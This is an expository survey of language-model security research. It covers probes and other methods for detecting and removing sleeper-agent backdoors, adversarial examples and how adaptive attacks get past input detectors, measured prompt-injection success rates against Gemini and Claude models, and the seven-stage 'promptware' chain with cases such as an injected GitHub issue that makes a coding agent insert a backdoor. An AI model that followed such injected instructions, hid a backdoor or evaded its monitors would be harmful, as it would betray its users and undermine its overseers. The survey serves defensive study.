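A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes an input. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), tested probes on the backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues had made. One way to build a probe is to record the model's activations on two contrasting sets of statements, such as ones where the model says it is doing something dangerous and ones where it says it isn't. The difference between the average activations for each set gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new input's activations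 lie along it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these probes had an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting statements contained no information about the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The false positive rate also depends on the threshold the developer sets. If a probe flags 0.5% of normal inputs and the trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the probe will raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real one.

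Such a probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning it before release, because it detects the backdoor only when the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limitation in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, where unusual attention patterns appeared only when the trigger was present.

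Haselhorst and colleagues try to get around this by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune a public model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger. The method ranks suspicious prompts for a person to investigate but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor.

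The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On four backdoored models from other researchers, including two from the 2024 competition, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. But they deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. That may be true for common topics, but including them probably made the test easier than a search for a rare topic.

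They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. This attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write by filling in masked words. Penalising the signal that its detector uses also removed the backdoor. The same detector flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of harmless prompts to clean models. The failure of both attacks is encouraging, but the defenders designed them, and a determined attacker might find a better one.

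### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these tests, though not always the ones who ran the test. This is hard to avoid, because measuring recall requires knowing which models are backdoored. As with filters for training data, the results apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

Attackers can use many other kinds of trigger. AISLE distinguishes triggers that are fixed tokens from ones that are concepts, such as which codebase a file belongs to. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings spread over a conversation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that triggers spread over several parts of a prompt are harder to detect. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct conceptual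 triggers. They already knew what the backdoor did, which a real defender usually wouldn't, and had only preliminary results when they stopped pursuing the idea.

Suppose 1% of downloaded models have a backdoor. If all the backdoors are of the kind on which Microsoft's scanner has 88% recall, and the scanner raises no false alarms, a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If they are all of a kind that the scanner can't detect, the probability remains 1%. Backdoors hidden with the cryptographic constructions described earlier would be of this second kind. The developer doesn't know how many real backdoors are of each kind, so 88% is not an estimate of the scanner's recall on models from public repositories.

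A test is more convincing when the people looking for backdoors are not the ones who planted them. The 2024 competition kept these groups separate, but it told the searchers what to expect. A test closer to real scanning would mix clean and backdoored models without telling the searchers which were which.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who can't find a backdoor can still try to remove it. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes works, but the training experiments showed that some backdoors survive it. Huang and colleagues tested a more elaborate method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

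Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original persisted in about 15% and partly survived in 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. The defender's next step, training the model not to act on the known trigger, was much more effective. Training it to carry on with the user's task despite the trigger reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action reduced the rate to below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

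Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them, though the subsequent training still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. All these experiments used one model and one set of agent tasks, and the researchers had planted the original backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoor designed to survive further training might be harder to remove.

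Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. Huang and colleagues review earlier research which found that pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against sophisticated attacks, although combining them can weaken or remove some backdoors. Choosing what to remove is difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch. The researchers had triggered prompts to help them find these features, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not have such prompts.

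When researchers know the trigger, they can check whether a backdoor has been removed by measuring the attack success rate before and after. They should look for every harmful action, not only the original one, or they will count a backdoor as removed when its trigger now causes a different action. They should also try variations of the trigger and make sure that it reaches the model. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* points out that software may shorten or summarise a long input before the model receives it, so an apparently robust model may never have received the trigger. Researchers also need to run enough tests, because a backdoor that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing no successes in 100 independent tries.

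A model may still detect a trigger after the attack stops working. Huang and colleagues had trained their models to announce a trigger before acting on it. After the refusal training, the models still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the harmful action. The researchers also found traces of an original backdoor in the middle layers of a model that had gone back to answering normally. Further training experiments would be needed to show whether such traces make a backdoor easier to restore.

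None of these measurements is possible when the backdoor is unknown. A developer could plant several known backdoors in a copy of the model, apply the removal method and count how many survive, but the result would apply only to similar backdoors. Searching for prompts that still cause bad behaviour is an unreliable alternative. In the experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, training against such prompts taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to detect. If the developer has a trustworthy copy of the base model and clean training data, repeating the fine-tuning from that copy is probably safer than trying to prove that a removal worked.

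## Adaptive tests: adversarial examples and input detectors

An attacker can design an input that makes a model fail even if the model has no backdoor, and can do the same to a check that is a trained model. Researchers have been proposing detectors for such inputs for about a decade, mostly for images, and others have broken many of them. These results help in judging the rates that developers now publish for prompt injection.

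### How tiny changes add up

A loss function L measures how wrong a model's answer is. During training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the input to make the loss large. For an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. For images, size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.031, the attacker may change every value by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels.

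*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results and accepts the image if the total is above zero. It rejects an image with a total of −2. The attacker then raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the total, so the 10,000 changes together add 5. The total becomes 3, and the classifier accepts the image. In general, the total changes by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so larger images give the attacker more room.

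Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the total would typically shift by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore handle noisy images well and still fail on adversarial examples.

For a neural network, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect on the loss of raising each pixel slightly. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

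x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

With ε = 0.25, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and bringing the image back within ε whenever the total change exceeds it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's output was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which is evidence that near-linearity is not the full explanation. The one-step method still works on such networks because it only needs a gradient that points roughly the right way.

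Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so attackers of language models often search by trying many wordings, scoring the model's responses and building on the wordings that score best.

### Where such inputs reach a pipeline

An adversarial example can get past a classifier that selects training data, such as the quality classifier in Dolma 3. Developers also use language models to select training data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google prepared examples to teach Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. A classifier removed responses in which the model had followed the attacker's instructions. Text that got past the classifier could have left a harmful response in the training data as an example of good behaviour, though the paper describes no such attack.

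*Phantom Transfer* comes closer to an attack on data selection, since its poisoned data got past a language-model judge. But Draganov and colleagues screened ordinary answers and did not optimise text against the judge, so their result does not show how much an attacker could gain by optimising.

A model that grades outputs is another target, whether it is a reward model or a language model used as an evaluator. An answer might earn a high score because of a feature the grader wrongly rewards. This can happen without an outside attacker, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the grader scores highly. An outsider could also plant text that the model quotes in its answer or that the grader reads while checking the work.

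The evidence on graders is more limited and mostly concerns poisoning. The attacks on reward models and on Anthropic's constitutional classifier both happen during training, so they do not show how often a carefully written answer can change an unpoisoned grader's verdict.

Graders also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Shi and colleagues tried using a language model to rank partly successful attacks, but it had difficulty with responses that called the right function with a placeholder in place of the private data. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, they instead checked for a function call containing the correct data. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this check, but the check requires a precise definition of success, which is rarely available for an essay or a code review.

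There is much more evidence about documents that an agent reads, including tests by Google and Anthropic. These tests cover prompt injection, and an injected instruction that an attacker has optimised against a particular model is also an adversarial example. The evidence about images is less clear. Google's tests mostly used text. Anthropic has tested agents that operate a graphical interface, but a screen can display an ordinary written instruction, so a high success rate there does not show that the attacker needed to alter pixels subtly.

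### Ten detectors, then nine defences, then thirteen

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One did not know the detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the trained detector.

One of these detectors was a network trained to put adversarial examples in an extra category. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the extra category in place, every attack succeeded, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. Another detector, a separate network, caught 98% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and this detector into a single function and searched for images that fooled both, and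 this attack also succeeded every time.

On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the same kind of detector did badly even in a static test. It could catch 70% of attacks only with a false positive rate of 40%. Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than previously believed, even against an attacker who did not try to evade them. Against tailored attacks, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

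Static tests overstated protection because the detectors had learned to recognise the output of particular attacks. Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection, so they left traces the detectors could find. Once the attacker includes the detector in the loss function, the search for an input that fools the classifier also removes those traces. Keeping the detector's weights secret may not help much, because an attacker can train a similar detector and attack that one. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

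A defence can also look strong because it disrupts the attack's search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning the defence made the gradient missing, random or useless. Adversarial examples still existed, but an attack that followed the gradient couldn't find them.

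If a defence cleans up each image with a program that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the program as usual but calculate the gradient as if the program had left the image unchanged. If the defence alters the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Four of the defences, tested on CIFAR-10 without additional protection, were left with 0% to 9% accuracy.

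Athalye and colleagues also list ways to check whether a test has missed attacks that exist. An attack that sees only the model's outputs should not do better than one with full access to the weights. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses. If the attacker may change the image without limit, the success rate should reach 100%. When a test breaks one of these rules, the attack was probably too weak, and the result is weak evidence about the defence.

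By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many earlier testers had reused an attack designed for another defence. Others had optimised a loss that did not match the attack's goal, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the original tests had. They defeated several detectors, for example, by altering an image until its internal representation matched that of an ordinary image from another class.

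No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. To judge a test described as "adaptive", a reader therefore also needs to know how hard the testers tried and whether they had a reason to want the defence to fail.

These results have limits too. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample. They aimed to show that the reported accuracy was too high, not to reduce it to zero. Their attackers also had full access to the model, which somebody planting a web page usually lacks. Still, the failure of so many different designs is what one would expect given Tramèr's later proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

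### What adversarial training achieved and cost

One method held up much better. Adversarial training creates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results.

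Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model on digits altered by their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of similar size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as the linear example would suggest. Errors on ordinary digits fell slightly. But the researchers tested the model with the same kind of attack they had used in training. When the model was wrong, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

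A later version trains on attacks with many steps. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it, and their attacks did not refute its developers' claims. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images.

Adversarial training with ten-step attacks adds ten gradient calculations to every training step, which makes training roughly eleven times as much work. Researchers had trouble applying it to ImageNet. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. Some studies also found lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial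 training alone.

### Classifiers for prompt injection

For language models, Google's tests are unusually informative because they compare static and adaptive attacks on the same defences. In Shi and colleagues' main scenarios, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry written by the attacker. The conversation contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends this information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private information or the rest of the conversation, so one malicious text has to work in many conversations.

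Three automated methods searched for such texts. One tried random additions and kept those that made success more likely. The other two used language models to write and revise instructions in ordinary language. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method always found a text that worked in over 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10.

Google then tested eight defences on the calendar scenario, where all three attack methods had reached a success rate of at least 96.8% without a defence. The table shows the highest success rate of any adaptive attack.

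| Defence | Highest adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Explanation and examples of injection, placed before the retrieved text | 98.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the retrieved text | 95.2% |
| Special markers label the retrieved text as untrusted | 82.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 75.0% |
| Gemini reviews the retrieved text and its own response | 66.2% |
| A separate model reviews the retrieved text and the response | 14.8% |
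| Warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text | 10.8% |
| A separate model reviews only the user's request and the response | 3.0% |

Even these figures may be too low, because the adaptive attacks were not always stronger. In 8 of 24 comparisons, static attacks, which were optimised against the undefended model, did better. The perplexity filter, for example, let through a static attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made it harder to search for attacks without making the model much safer, which resembles the problem with obfuscated gradients. They recommend testing with both static and adaptive attacks.

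The best defence checks only whether the response makes sense given the user's request. It isn't given the attacker's text, so the attacker can't address it directly. This works well when the user wants a summary and the agent changes a calendar entry. It would probably work less well for a coding agent told to fix a bug, because that task could involve a much wider range of actions. Shi and colleagues warn that the classifiers and the warning are probably too closely suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call. The warning also gets in the way when a user wants to share private information.

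The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Google measured these on two versions of the earlier Gemini 1.5, using 10,000 summaries of spam emails with no injected instructions. The separate model that reviewed the retrieved text flagged 31.1% of them with the larger version and 82.1% with the smaller one. Its developers had trained it to find content that violated safety policies, and spam may have looked similar, so the rate for ordinary email could be much lower. When Gemini 1.5 reviewed its own responses, it flagged at most 2% of the harmless summaries and, in a static test, caught 91% to 100% of attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, an adaptive attack on Gemini 2.0 got past that kind of review 66.2% of the time.

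The perplexity filter had a false positive rate of 1% by design. For an agent that reads 2,000 files a day, that would mean 20 false alarms. If each one stops the agent until a person responds, people may begin to approve the flagged files without looking at them.

Google also used adversarial training for Gemini 2.5 and reports no noticeable loss of general ability. In a static test, 1,799 prompts containing attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. New attacks designed for Gemini 2.5 succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The static test covered more kinds of task, so the choice of scenario may explain part of the difference. Even so, 18% would have been a very misleading estimate of how often the new attacks succeeded in the calendar scenario.

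The training helped most against texts with random additions, whose success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% for email and from 98.6% to zero for the calendar. Instructions in ordinary language were harder to stop. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of the most successful attack from 94.6% to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0. So the training may have made the warning more effective, even though it seemed almost useless by itself in this scenario.

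Google's results are not unusual. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for language models, although the original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

### Rates in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and some of them show how success grows when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

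1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 4.7% per attempt, an attacker would need 15 attempts for an even chance of success. At 0.2%, the number is 347.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

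| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10% of situations and never in the rest. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average, so the formula predicts a success rate of over 99% after 100 attempts. The actual rate would be only 10%, because the attack never works in the other 90% of situations. Even when the average rate is low, the agent may therefore be almost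 certain to obey a persistent attacker in a few situations.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. A text that works in one conversation may also work in thousands of others, so an attacker who sends it to many people can have many successes at once.

A system that blocks senders after several failed attempts would not detect attempts made elsewhere. The attack that reached 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries to develop, but an attacker could make such queries from a private account and then send the victim a single message.

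The setting also has a large effect. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. For Opus 5 working as a browser agent, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose situations at random, so their success rate could be higher.

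Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included. It also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested, so resistance to injected instructions doesn't imply resistance to a malicious user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models in adaptive tests of coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical interfaces. Most of these tests left out the additional safeguards in Anthropic's products, so attacks may succeed less often against the products themselves.

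False positives are harder to compare. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, but this rate covers user requests, not harmless documents that an injection detector might flag. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 describes a trade-off in its cybersecurity safeguards, where the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against misuse while it worked on reducing false positives.

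Progress is also uneven across developers. In the comparison that Schneier reproduces, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against the older GPT-5.5. The most resistant model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. These are Anthropic's figures for its competitors, so independent replication would be valuable. They fit what Shi and colleagues observed about Gemini, whose general ability had improved dramatically without a similar gain in resistance to injection. Models that follow instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

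### What an imperfect detector is worth

Shi and colleagues argue that combining defences makes attacks more complex and expensive and pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to notice, but they do not claim that any of their defences makes a model immune. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

There is good evidence that imperfect defences stop common attacks. Most of the old attacks on Gemini 2.0 failed on Gemini 2.5, and that static test approximates an attacker who only copies known texts. Carlini and Wagner's 98.5% detection rate also held against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. If most attackers put in little effort, such checks could prevent most incidents.

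The evidence that defences raise an attacker's costs is weaker. Against the eight defences on Gemini 2.0, the search method that had worked best on the undefended model needed between 540 and 3,780 queries to find its best text, compared with 4,320 without a defence. Some of the defences greatly reduced the success rate of that text, but they did not make the search longer. Even a hundredfold increase on $10 would be only $1,000, which might deter a prankster but not someone who hopes to get malicious code into a widely used package.

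The value of a static test result therefore depends on whether the attacker can practise. Someone who plants text for a future training run usually can't, but someone who attacks a commercial coding agent can buy access to the same product and keep trying until something works. The acceptable success rate also depends on the damage an attack could do. A 2% chance of success within 15 attempts may be acceptable for an agent that only drafts summaries for a person to read, but it is high for one that can publish software without review.

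## Case analysis: how promptware attacks work and which checks they pass

Published success rates for prompt injection mostly measure single harmful actions, such as sending a passport number to an attacker. An agent that follows an injected instruction once can also save the attacker's instructions for later, pass them on to other agents or edit a file that the next stage of a pipeline relies on. In a case analysis, researchers trace an attack through all these steps and look for the checks it passed.

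### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and read or change the whole database. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, even if it contains SQL.

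In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Suppose a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Nothing in the model's design ensures that it treats the recruiter's text as instructions and the CV only as data. Developers can mark the CV as untrusted or train the model to ignore commands in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that language models may be a poor choice for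 systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Chat software labels each part of the sequence with a role, such as user or tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify who is speaking by how a text sounds rather than by its label. They built probes that detect, from a model's internal activations, which speaker it attributes a text to, and found that injected text was attributed to the trusted speaker it imitated. When they inserted forged reasoning that the models treated as their own, attacks on leading models succeeded 60% of the time, but almost never did without it. The degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model had generated any tokens. A developer who runs the model could perhaps use this as a warning signal, although attackers might learn to evade such a probe, as they did with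 the detectors for altered images.

### From a jammed email assistant to seven stages

*A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, August 2024) introduced the term "promptware" for inputs that turn an application's model against the application. Its first example was an email that put an assistant into an endless loop, which ran up charges and kept the assistant from serving its user. An attacker had to know the application's internal steps to write the email.

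Their second example needed no such knowledge. The text told the model to set aside its safeguards, work out what the application was for, list its valuable assets, think of ways to cause harm, choose one and carry it out. In a shop's chatbot, this led to database changes that could have given the user unauthorised discounts. The researchers built both applications themselves for testing.

In that account, every attack included jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, no longer require this. An instruction to open a link or edit a file may need no jailbreak, because agents do such things all day. A filter that looks for jailbreaks would then have nothing to find. Their chain has seven stages:

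1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. It may arrive in a web page, an email or a bug report.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to ignore its safety training or the application's rules. In conventional hacking, this stage means gaining an administrator's rights.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model work out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
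4. Persistence: the instructions remain somewhere the application will read them again.
5. Command and control: the stored instructions tell the application to fetch new ones from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal later.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Action on objective: the application does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data, moving money or running a program.

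Attackers can skip or combine stages, although command and control depends on persistence. In promptware, the victim's own model does the reconnaissance after the break-in, whereas in a conventional attack it happens beforehand, when a defender might notice somebody probing the system. An attacker who already knows the target application doesn't need reconnaissance.

A 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant covers five stages. The researchers gained initial access by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions gave the assistant a new role, which led it beyond its normal task. The invitation stayed in the calendar, where the assistant would read it when the user asked about upcoming meetings. After the user sent an ordinary polite reply, the assistant opened the video-call application Zoom (lateral movement) and streamed video of the user.

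An attack can also spread from one user to another. In a 2024 demonstration, an email contained instructions that made an AI email assistant copy those instructions and private information into new emails it drafted. Once the user sent one, the recipient's assistant could do the same.

Both attacks need a way to send something to the victim. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker instead takes over resource names that language models tend to invent, then waits for agents to fetch the resources. A provenance record would offer little protection if it only confirmed that a resource came from its publisher, who in this case is the attacker.

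### What the 36 cases cover

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages the cases covered.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025–2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
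| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

These figures come from the paper's summary table and match its case-by-case listing. Its abstract reports at least 21 cases that reached four stages, while its introduction reports at least 15. No case covered more than five stages.

Attacks clearly became more elaborate, partly because applications gained memory, tools and permission to run code, which made longer chains possible. But Brodt and colleagues chose the cases for their prominence, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to publish an attack that goes further than earlier ones. The rise from none of three cases to 15 of 21 is therefore weak evidence of what criminals do.

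The stage counts also involve judgement. In three of the attacks on office software, the listing counts automatic retrieval or an automatic tool call as privilege escalation, although neither obviously fits the definition of jailbreaking. Without this stage, each of those attacks would have three stages, leaving 19 cases with four or more. An issue on the code-hosting site GitHub counts as persistence in one case but not in another.

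Some cases did cause real losses. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, on the 482nd attempt. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found malicious instructions on public web pages but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

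### Whether "malware" is the right comparison

The first version of the paper by Brodt and colleagues, from January 2026, had "Multi-Step Malware" in its title. The revised title has "Malware Delivery Mechanism", which fits the cases better. Only two of the 36 attacks kept remote control of an application through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot. Attacks on the coding agent Devin and on Claude's computer-use feature instead used a prompt to run code on the machine, and conventional malware then took over. Ordinary antivirus software and network monitoring may detect the attack from that point.

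Security analysts often examine a suspicious program by running it in an isolated environment, where the computer executes any malware exactly as written. A single harmless run is much weaker evidence when a model processes a suspicious document, because the model may ignore an injected instruction once and follow it the next time.

The word may also suggest the wrong remedy. Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, a security vendor's blog post, welcomes the paper but objects that it relies too heavily on the malware analogy and says too little about the architectural controls that prevent damage. This criticism is only partly fair to the revised paper, which reviews such controls and advises defenders to assume the attacker's text will reach the model.

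OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, in which a con artist deceives a person. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading. One problem with it is that people vary more than copies of a model, which all have the same weights. A text that deceives one copy therefore has a good chance of deceiving the others.

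David C offers a third comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". This seems the most useful of the three comparisons for designing checks, because it directs attention to what the agent has permission to do. The stages are useful whatever they are called. For example, an agent that keeps no long-term memory can't carry a poisoned memory into its next session, however good the attacker's wording is.

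### A bug report and a coding agent

Anyone can file an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, on most public software projects. If the maintainer assigns it to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, the agent reads the issue and writes the change. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates an issue that tricks the agent into adding a backdoor to the project, meaning a concealed way into the program rather than behaviour planted in a model. According to Brodt and colleagues, such a change can pass human code review. They divide the attack into four stages: the issue is initial access, the disguised instructions are privilege escalation, the software supply chain is the route for lateral movement, and the inserted backdoor is the objective.

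*Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a similar attack, in which the agent adds a weakness to the project's automated build process that the attacker can then exploit from an ordinary account. The maintainer cannot see the malicious text when assigning the issue, even by downloading its raw content. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws that the company found and fixed in Copilot's agent mode for a code editor. With these flaws, a malicious issue could have led the agent to leak access tokens, which work like passwords, or to run code without the user's confirmation.

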